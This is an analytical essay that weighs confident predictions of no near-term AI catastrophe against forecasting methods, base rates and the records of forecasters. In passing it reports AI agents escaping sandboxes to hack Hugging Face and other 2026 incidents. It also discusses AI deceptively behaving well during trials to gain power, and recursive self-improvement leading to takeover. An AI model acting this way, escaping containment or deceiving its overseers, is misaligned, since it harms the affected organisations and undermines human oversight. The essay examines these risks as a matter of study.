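# Confident near-term claims that AI poses no catastrophic risk, tested against surveys, base rates and forecasting records

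## What must a prediction about AI risk state before it can be checked?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to outperform people at most mental work, and researchers, executives and commentators disagree about how dangerous that would be. Some see a serious chance that AI will kill most of humanity or take control of its future. Others say with near certainty that neither will happen, at least in the coming years. Much of this debate is conducted in single sentences, which are easy to misread. For example, "AI will not kill us in the next five years" and "there is a 5% chance that AI eventually will" may both be right, even though they seem to come from opposing sides. Someone who expects dangerous systems to arrive in the 2040s could believe both.

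To be checkable, a prediction about AI risk must state an outcome, a deadline and how likely the speaker thinks the outcome is. The deadline is especially important because, without one, no number of years without a catastrophe can confirm a denial of the risk or refute a warning about it. The catastrophe could still come later, and if it did, it would refute the denial.

Public statements often lack at least one of these parts. Confident denials are claims that the probability of an AI catastrophe by some stated or implied date is zero or too small to matter. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, came close to a complete prediction in September 2026, when he told CBS that by 2030 "there is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Fortune). He gave a number and a date, but "the end of the world" could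 mean human extinction or something much milder. Fortune's summary line left out the date, which turned a forecast about the next four years into a denial with no time limit.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus was more exact about the outcome. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030, though his headline gives no probability. He also grants that superintelligent machines, which would surpass people at nearly every mental task, will presumably exist eventually, so his claim about 2030 does not settle what happens later. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the company AMI Labs, dismissed fears of extinction in an Axios interview, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), and said that human-level AI would not come "for quite a while", which could mean eight years or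 eighty. The summary line of a Fortune commentary by Messer (2026), *The death of humanity*, says "It is not coming", which is the least specific claim of all.

Warnings about AI also often lack a time frame and a clear definition of disaster. People in the field quote figures for "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several, mostly without a time frame, including 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hinton called such numbers a wild guess.

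Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, supplied all three parts in a post that Marcus quotes. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". The probability would have to be more precise before anyone could grade the prediction, since ">10%" covers both 11% and 90%.

### Naming the outcome

From here on, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of living people within five years, which today would be over 800 million deaths. The Second World War, which killed roughly 3% of humanity, would not qualify. The definition comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast and debate threats to humanity, according to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Other writers use a much lower threshold. *Dimensional Characterization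 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts "several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global social and political order as catastrophic. The Covid-19 pandemic would meet that definition. A person could therefore think a "catastrophic" AI accident likely under one definition and very unlikely under the other. Damage below the 10% threshold, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital network and delaying surgery, is a harm event.

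Extinction means the death of all humans, or nearly all where a source sets a threshold. The tournament's threshold was a population below 5,000, so a plague that left only 4,000 survivors would have counted as extinction. It would not count under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which requires every member of the species to have disappeared.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which includes permanent disempowerment. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the simpler view that the term means only human extinction. If automated systems ran every government and company, and no vote, strike or revolt could ever again change the direction of events, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died and people lived comfortably. Sienicki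 and Sienicki point out that avoiding one of these endpoints does not show that humanity has avoided the others. Even a very good argument that AI could never kill everyone therefore does not rule out disempowerment.

Survey questions can also leave the outcome and the date unclear. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large poll of AI researchers, respondents to one question had to give a single probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date (reproduced word for word in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Two researchers who answered 5% might have been thinking of different disasters in different centuries.

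The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, while the tournament's generalist forecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI. Hadshar warns against comparing the two directly because Ord's outcome is broader and his horizon is 2120, against 2100 for the tournament. Some of the disagreement is surely real, but we can't tell how much from those two numbers.

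Forecasts about AI's progress can also seem to conflict when they predict different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be correct, because one forecasts when a capability will exist and the other when it will change the economy.

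### From a yearly hazard to a total risk

Predictions with different horizons need a common unit. The usual one is the annual hazard, written h: the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h. The chance of getting through n years in a row, if the hazard stays the same, is (1 − h)^n. The total risk over n years is whatever remains:

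total risk = 1 − (1 − h)^n

If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 0.1% a year, the total risk is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%, over fifty years, but only about 0.5% over the first five. Someone who believes there is a 5% risk over half a century can therefore also be more than 99% sure that no catastrophe will happen in the next five years.

The formula can also convert a cumulative probability into an annual one. Hubinger's 10%, taken as exact and spread evenly over ten years, is a hazard of about 1.05% a year, or roughly 4% in total from the date of his post to the end of 2030. It is fairer to compare Huang's 0% with this 4% than with the original 10%, which makes the gap between their estimates smaller, but still large.

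Spreading a risk evenly across years is probably a bad simplification for AI. The hazard may rise as AI improves, because later systems may be able to cause a catastrophe that today's cannot. It could also fall later if safeguards catch up. If the hazard changes, each year has its own value, and the total risk over n years is 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

Forecasters seem to expect the yearly risk to rise. According to Hadshar, the generalists in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. If the yearly risk implied by their 2030 figure stayed constant, the total by 2100 would be about 0.1%, roughly a twentieth of their actual figure. On a view like theirs, being nearly certain that AI will cause no catastrophe this decade is little reason to be confident about the rest of the century.

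### Where a probability comes from and how to grade it

A forecaster with no special knowledge can start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Suppose a river flooded in 5 of the last 50 springs, a base rate of 10%. Now suppose this winter brought heavy snow, and the river flooded after 4 of the 8 snowiest winters, a base rate of 50%. Both figures are correct, and arithmetic alone can't determine which reference class fits the coming spring better. Choosing a reference class is much harder for AI, because no past case involves machines that outthink people, and much of the dispute is about which past cases resemble AI.

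Once outcomes are known, a reader can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, so a single dry day does not show that 80% was wrong. Calibration is also only one part of forecasting skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone choose a day to be outdoors.

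Scoring rules reward both virtues by grading each probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80% rain:

- if it rains, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
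- if it stays dry, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A forecaster who shrugs and says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. The same 80% forecast of rain scores −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, if it rains and −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, if it does not. Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the probability she believes, without shading it towards boldness or caution.

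The Brier and logarithmic rules penalize mistaken certainty differently. A forecaster who says "0%" and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but later successes can still improve the average. The logarithmic penalty is infinite, so no later success can offset it. A forecaster who means "very unlikely" therefore has good reason to say 0.1% or 0.01% and keep zero for what is impossible. If the event doesn't occur, 0% and 1% get nearly the same score under either rule, which is one reason rare events are poor tests of forecasters.

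### How far an observation should move a reader

People who start from different probabilities can still agree on how strongly a new observation counts. The likelihood ratio measures this as how many times more probable the observation is under one view than under another. Suppose you wonder at seven in the evening whether a colleague is still in the office, and you put the odds that she is at 1 to 3. Then you see her coat on its hook. The coat is there 90% of the time when she is in, and perhaps 10% of the time when she has gone home, because she sometimes forgets it. The likelihood ratio is 90 to 10, or 9. Multiplying the original odds by 9 gives 9 to 3, a 75% probability that she is in.

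If she usually left the coat there all week, the ratio would have been 1 and you would have learned nothing from the coat. Similarly, an impressive new AI model is weak evidence about risk if optimists and pessimists both expected it, even if each side claims it as support. The useful observations help answer a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's estimate of the risk.

### Why anyone should care about a forecaster's record

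Few readers can set aside track records and judge the arguments directly, so most have to decide whom to believe. Even specialists with decades of experience disagree about whether a training method will produce a system that conceals its aims, and whether present methods can reach human-level ability at all.

Public figures often advise people to distrust those who make claims about AI. "Don't listen to CEOs", LeCun told Axios, because they have a vested interest in making their products look powerful. Huang said of the executives who issue warnings that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", in an interview that Hong reported. But Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which the AI industry runs, and LeCun's company is building systems meant to overcome the limits he sees in today's models. Nearly everyone with inside knowledge has some stake in the debate, but they can still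 be right.

An outsider can check a record of past predictions without understanding how a neural network works. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, on questions about topics such as elections and oil prices. Domain experts are specialists in the subject of the forecast, whatever their forecasting record, such as virologists who estimate the chance of a pandemic. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise on AGI. They also caution that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

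The first evidence on that point is discouraging. After 38 of the 2022 tournament's short-run questions had resolved, the organisers compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

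## What reasons are given for saying that AI poses no catastrophic risk soon?

Forecasting records can't settle the dispute yet, so readers have to judge the arguments. People who expect no AI catastrophe soon mostly give one of four reasons: that today's systems lack the abilities a dangerous machine would need, that the sudden takeoff in AI's abilities some people feared has not come, that society adopts new technology slowly enough to keep control of it, or that nobody has observed the mechanisms a catastrophe would require. Many also argue from base rates, citing past alarms that came to nothing.

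### Today's systems are not capable enough

Yann LeCun is the best-known holder of the first view. TechSpot reported that he called warnings of a threat to humanity "ridiculous" in 2023 and "complete B.S." in 2024. He argued at the time that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. In his view, a machine would need these abilities to threaten humanity, so LLMs pose no such threat. He thinks better LLMs wouldn't either, because this kind of system will never reach human-level intelligence.

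LeCun's list of missing abilities has since become shorter. In May 2026 he told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", which is a weaker claim than saying they can't reason. In Seoul that October he said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (Park 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*, in Korean). Software is a large exception because AI is itself software. He still concluded that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity.

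An argument about current AI systems applies only until different systems replace them. In 2025 LeCun was optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, probably through a different design, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. Someone could therefore accept all his claims about LLMs and still worry about catastrophic risk in the 2030s.

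For that period, LeCun argues instead that developers will give future systems explicit objectives and built-in guardrails, which would make them safe in the way that careful engineering and regulation make airliners safe. He also expects progress to be too gradual for a superhuman AI to appear suddenly and take over. Both are predictions about how people will build AI, and the limits of today's models are weak evidence for them.

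In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents did exactly what people had asked of them. He blamed leaks in the sandboxes, which are meant to seal off untrusted software while developers run it, and said many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. He may be right about the cause, but this makes his forecast of safe design harder to believe, because the labs failed to contain systems that he considers too weak to be dangerous, and some of the same labs may build the stronger ones. Aviation also became safe partly because engineers could learn from crashes, which nobody could do after an extinction.

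The computer scientist Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that many key innovations are still missing. Marcus adds that even a superintelligent machine with a motive to kill everyone would need a workable way to do it, and that he has never seen a sophisticated account of one. His objection applies mainly to extinction, because an attack that killed a tenth of humanity would be far easier to carry out than one that left no survivors.

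The argument from missing abilities appeared to gain experimental support in August 2024, when the University of Bath (2024) announced that LLMs "pose no existential threat to humanity". The announcement was based on a study by its own researchers and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The team ran thousands of experiments on about 20 models and 22 tasks to explain so-called emergent abilities. These are skills that nobody trained a model to have and that seem to appear as models grow, such as answering questions about social situations.

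The researchers favoured in-context learning as the explanation. This is a model's ability to work out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", for instance, a model can often mark a fourth. This explanation is simpler than supposing that larger models had come to understand such situations. The team found no emergent complex reasoning, and concluded that in-context learning, together with memory and skill with language, could account for what the models did well and badly.

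Even if that finding is correct, concluding "no existential threat" requires two more assumptions. One is that later models would have the same limits. The university did forecast this, writing that LLMs were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew. The other is that AI could only become an existential threat through abilities that nobody predicted. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, described the fear in roughly those terms. But a company can also deliberately train a model to reason and plan, and those abilities could be dangerous even if everyone had predicted them.

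The forecast about reasoning was wrong. A month after the announcement, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems step by step before answering. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That proof took complex reasoning by any sensible definition. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

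The study may still be right about the models it tested. Developers improved reasoning partly by training for it, so the improvement does not show that reasoning emerges from size alone. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, was more careful than the headline and said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". The university's statement that LLMs are "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" now looks less accurate, given what happened at Hugging Face.

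### The feared takeoff has not come

David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as reported in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints his post in full and endorses it. On Sacks's account, people who predicted doom expected a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. Sacks saw no sign of one company pulling away from the rest, as such a takeoff would imply, and concluded that the predictions had failed. He based this on four observations, which have held up to different degrees.

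The first reason was that the leading models had similar abilities, and they still do. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of AI ability and scored three points lower on another, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Sacks also observed that companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible in a rapid takeoff. The leading companies are still close enough for this to happen, but it is weaker evidence than he suggested. If they all used AI to speed up their research by similar amounts, they could all accelerate and still stay level with one another.

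His observation that models were becoming more specialised, for example in coding or mathematics, has held up less well. The top models are general-purpose systems that compete on the same broad tests. Google has also begun to produce new mathematical proofs, so mathematics has not become one company's speciality.

Finally, Sacks wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their output. People still choose the overall goals. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, and an agent can work for days on one assignment, choosing the intermediate steps itself. Some of those steps can be harmful, as they were in the attack on Hugging Face. Lean has also reduced the need for people to check mathematical proofs line by line. None of this amounts to a takeoff, but AI doing much of the work of building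 AI is one thing a takeoff would require.

Sacks gave no time horizon and admitted that the situation "could change". His claim that the warnings had already failed was premature, because *AI 2027*, the best-known takeoff scenario of 2025, put the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027. Mowshowitz objected to a series of similar declarations that summer, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. He compared them to saying in 1911 that a 1906 warning of a growing risk of war between the great powers had been a false alarm. He also likened the people making them to someone who was told in November 2019 that Covid was probably coming and dismissed the warning in February 2020 because no one they knew was ill.

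Mowshowitz chose examples in which the warning came true, so they can't show that warnings about AI will come true. But they illustrate why an uneventful period is weak evidence against a warning that covers a longer one. The same standard applies to Mowshowitz, who wrote in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year and also might not. A 2027 without them would count against that view only a little, and how much depends on how likely he thinks their arrival is.

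AI could also cause a disaster without a takeoff by a single company. People could use it to make weapons, or several companies' systems could gradually take over decisions until nobody could reverse the process. Sacks himself worries that corporations and the state could together use AI for censorship and control, although he thinks competition between companies makes this less likely. If such a regime became permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe even if no AI system had disobeyed its operators.

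### Society adopts AI slowly and keeps control of it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They set out this thesis in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Some people read GPT-5's poor reception as support for it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told such readers that they might have misunderstood the thesis, which does not depend on AI's abilities levelling off.

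Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI brings benefits and harms mainly when people use it, and much less when researchers invent a new method. They expect use in important settings to spread over decades, because organisations must build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators, and they argue that people can find faults and develop controls in the meantime. They conclude that people can stay in control of advanced AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

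People who say AI poses no catastrophic risk soon have good historical evidence that new technology is adopted slowly. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. AI shows signs of the same delay. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

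Errors also slow adoption. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This was partly because the model had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help to warn doctors before they prescribe treatment.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption makes AI safer because people can test a system before they trust it with anything important. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before giving it more important work. They also expect careless companies to do worse in the market. In self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did better than Cruise, which took more risks and lost its licence. They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people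 who use AI. They predict that it will not meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The trial period offers less protection against people who misuse AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. A hacker can use AI to attack a hospital without waiting for the hospital to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor think better defences can contain the danger, but they grant that schools, hospitals and power grids "will be at real risk" and that the US government has been slow to prepare.

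They were replying to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, in which the journalist Thompson (2026) accepts their view of jobs but not their view of safety. Labour market data supported their view of jobs when Thompson wrote, with American unemployment below 5% and employment rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable, but those data do not address Thompson's objection about safety. Thompson argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers, which makes earlier technologies a poor guide to its risks.

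The trial period also can't stop harm that happens before anyone adopts a system. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were meant to be in sandboxes, so no customer's caution could have prevented the attack. An AI might also behave well during its trial because it had learned that good behaviour would earn it more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They expect AI to help detect it and point out that developers can examine a system's inner workings. It is still unknown how well these methods will work on systems much more capable than today's.

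The essay's claim is more about speed than about the size of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. The median outcome could be good even if one outcome in ten were terrible. They exclude military AI. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developer's or user's intent and causes a disaster, the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until better measurements settled the question. A speculative risk in this sense can still be large enough to plan for.

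Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the thesis holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation of systems builds a better one. Recursive self-improvement would weaken the comparison with electricity, because people designed each new generation of power stations.

Narayanan and Kapoor helped to test how close this is. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and AI use. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed some impressive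 ideas but dropped them on the basis of poor data, gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

This is useful evidence against the idea that AI research is already fully automated, but the sample is tiny. The reviewers also knew the papers came from AI and may have preferred their own approach. The team acknowledges both problems, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's public commitment to one side of the debate. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months later does not contradict the result, because a computer can check a proof but not the success of open-ended research.

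It matters a great deal how much of AI research can be automated. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half of the research work 100 times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, research goes about 9 times as fast, and at 99% it goes about 50 times as fast. Current agents could therefore be very good at most research tasks without causing explosive progress, but automating the last few tasks would speed up research far more.

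### Nobody has observed the required mechanisms

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the management scholar El Louadi (2025) argues from the lack of such self-improvement that near-term catastrophe deserves a low probability. He was responding to *AI 2027* and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his reading, both require three events in sequence: AI starts to improve itself in a sustained way, becomes a superintelligence with strategic aims of its own, and then turns out to be lethally and irreparably misaligned. Nobody had observed any of these by 30 November 2025, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion.

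El Louadi offers two graphs as evidence that AI does not improve itself, but neither shows this. The first is a smooth curve of AI performance from 2012 to 2025 with no sudden acceleration. He calculated this curve from the growth in computing power, using a standard formula, rather than plotting measured performance. The formula does not account for better training methods, so if AI had begun to design them, the curve would not show the resulting progress.

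The second graph compares spending on research with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on the exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks, even if the models are improving quickly at harder work.

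El Louadi also argues that talk of extinction distracts the public from surveillance, job losses and the power of a few companies. This may be true, and those harms may deserve more attention, but neither point is direct evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

His main argument is still worth taking seriously. A lack of evidence can count against a theory, but only to the extent that the theory predicted evidence by now. The usual reply, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is therefore too simple.

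Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that dangerous self-improvement is possible with current methods, and thinks that if it is possible, there was an 80% chance of seeing it by November 2025. Not seeing it by then should cut the reader's confidence to about 17%. If that chance was only 5%, confidence should fall to about 49%.

The second case is closer to what the people El Louadi criticises believed, since *AI 2027* predicted superhuman AI two years later. In his own table, the danger from misaligned superintelligence is at least five to ten years away, so he had little reason to expect it in 2025. The sixty years since Good's proposal are also almost no evidence against it. For most of that time computers were far too weak to redesign themselves, whether or not Good was right about what would happen once they could. Newport makes a similar mistake when he dismisses self-improvement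 as a trope from the 1960s, because the age of an idea is little evidence of whether it is correct.

A more informative question is which early signs should be visible by now if the risk is real. If AI is on the way to improving itself, it should be doing a growing share of AI research. It is, although the rejected papers suggest that it still lacks the judgement to do the whole job.

If misalignment is a serious problem, we should also see capable systems pursuing goals in ways their developers didn't want. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that some deception had already appeared in leading models. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists two more incidents from 2026, one involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal.

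LeCun's explanation that the agents did as people asked does not rule out misalignment. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, a system can follow its instructions exactly and still be misaligned if they failed to capture what the person wanted. These incidents are some evidence for the risk, but not strong evidence, because LeCun would also expect insecure sandboxes to leak. They also do not show AI systems with long-term plans to gain power.

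The last event in El Louadi's chain is different, because nobody could observe a failure that killed everyone and then use it as a warning. Both sides would expect that it has not happened yet. El Louadi concedes that his evidence does not rule out a future acceleration, so his conclusion is more cautious than his claim to have refuted each link in the chain.

| Argument | Main premise | Horizon | What can be checked | Result by December 2026 |
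|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing abilities (LeCun; the Bath and Darmstadt team) | Today's AI lacks abilities that a dangerous system would need | As long as today's designs remain the best; LeCun thought in 2025 that human-level AI could come in 5–10 years | Whether LLMs learn complex reasoning | They have, most clearly in mathematics. LeCun still thinks they lack an understanding of the physical world |
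| No takeoff (Sacks) | In a takeoff, one company would pull far ahead | None given; Sacks said the situation "could change" | Whether the leading models stay level, and how much of the work people still do | The top models are still roughly level, but AI writes most of the leading labs' code |
| Slow adoption (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Important uses spread over decades, which gives people time to keep control | Decades, unless something like recursive self-improvement intervenes | How fast AI changes work, and whether agents can do open-ended research | Effects on jobs were modest as of May, and agents failed both research tests. Harm has occurred before adoption |
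| No observed mechanism (El Louadi) | Nobody has seen sustained self-improvement or lethal misalignment | "Near-term", with no date | Whether these mechanisms, or early signs of them, appear | No full mechanism has appeared, but there are early signs of automated research and misalignment |

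## How small a probability can an argument for safety support?

Some of the arguments for safety already look weaker than when people first made them, and the rest could fail too. However convincing an argument seems, the chance that it is wrong limits how low a probability it can support. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out this limit for scientific reports on possible catastrophes. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, they point out, that is only the chance of disaster if the reasoning is sound. A reader who wants the actual chance has to allow for mistakes:

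P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

- P(X) is the probability of the catastrophe, all things considered.
- P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not A) is the probability that it is flawed. They add up to 1.
- P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report.
- P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. It may still be low, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

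Suppose an argument implies that the risk of an AI catastrophe by some date is one in a million, and we are 99% sure that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, we think the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.05%. This is about 500 times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is unsound. If the argument had implied a risk of one in a trillion, or even zero, the overall risk would still be about 0.05%.

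Under the formula, a person with these beliefs can be 99.95% confident that no catastrophe will happen, but can't put the risk at "0%". Whether 0.05% is too small to matter depends on the stakes. For an event that would kill 800 million people, it amounts to 400,000 expected deaths.

### The particle collider

Ord and his co-authors tested their formula on particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before one called RHIC opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert every atom it touched into more of the same until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe, and the Moon and stars have survived them. One team calculated from this that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

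The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the team had calculated.

The safety case contained a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can only live on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody could have known that during those five years.

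The next dispute concerned the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which some people feared would create a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. No human argument is reliable enough to support so small a number. But the written safety case, by Mangano and Steven Giddings, was much better than the number suggests because it had three layers. They first argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, any stable ones should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made such black holes without harming the Earth. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

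Layers like these help a lot if they are independent. If each of three independent arguments has a 10% chance of failing, and any one of them would be enough to establish safety, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. The reasons for expecting no AI catastrophe soon are less independent. If AI took over AI research, for instance, it might supply the abilities that today's systems lack, set off a takeoff and make past technologies a poor guide. If there is a 5% chance that all three happen together, adding arguments that would also fail in that case can't bring the chance of a joint failure below 5%.

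Ord and colleagues sort flaws into three kinds: a wrong background theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the calculations. Their example of a bad model comes from the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one type of lithium. Arguments about AI contain few calculations, so their most likely flaw is a false premise, such as the Bath and Darmstadt team's assumption that later language models would have the same limits as the ones they tested.

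### How often are certain people wrong?

Journal retraction rates are a rough guide to how often arguments fail. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. An argument made in an interview has usually been checked much less than a journal article.

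Forecasting studies provide more direct evidence about extreme confidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), according to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that events the experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15% of the time, and that more than a quarter of the events they had called sure things did not happen.

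Rounding may explain part of the 15%. According to *Expert Political judgment*, an online summary of the study, the experts rated each of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, so an expert who thought an outcome had a 4% chance might reasonably have rounded it to 0. But rounding could explain a rate of only about 5%. Tetlock found a similar gap at high confidence. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he told Knowledge at Wharton that events to which experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

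A later tournament gave a similar result with better methods. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts on 344 questions. The forecasters were well calibrated overall, but they were right only 84% of the time when they were absolutely certain of an outcome, compared with 90% when they claimed to be 95% sure.

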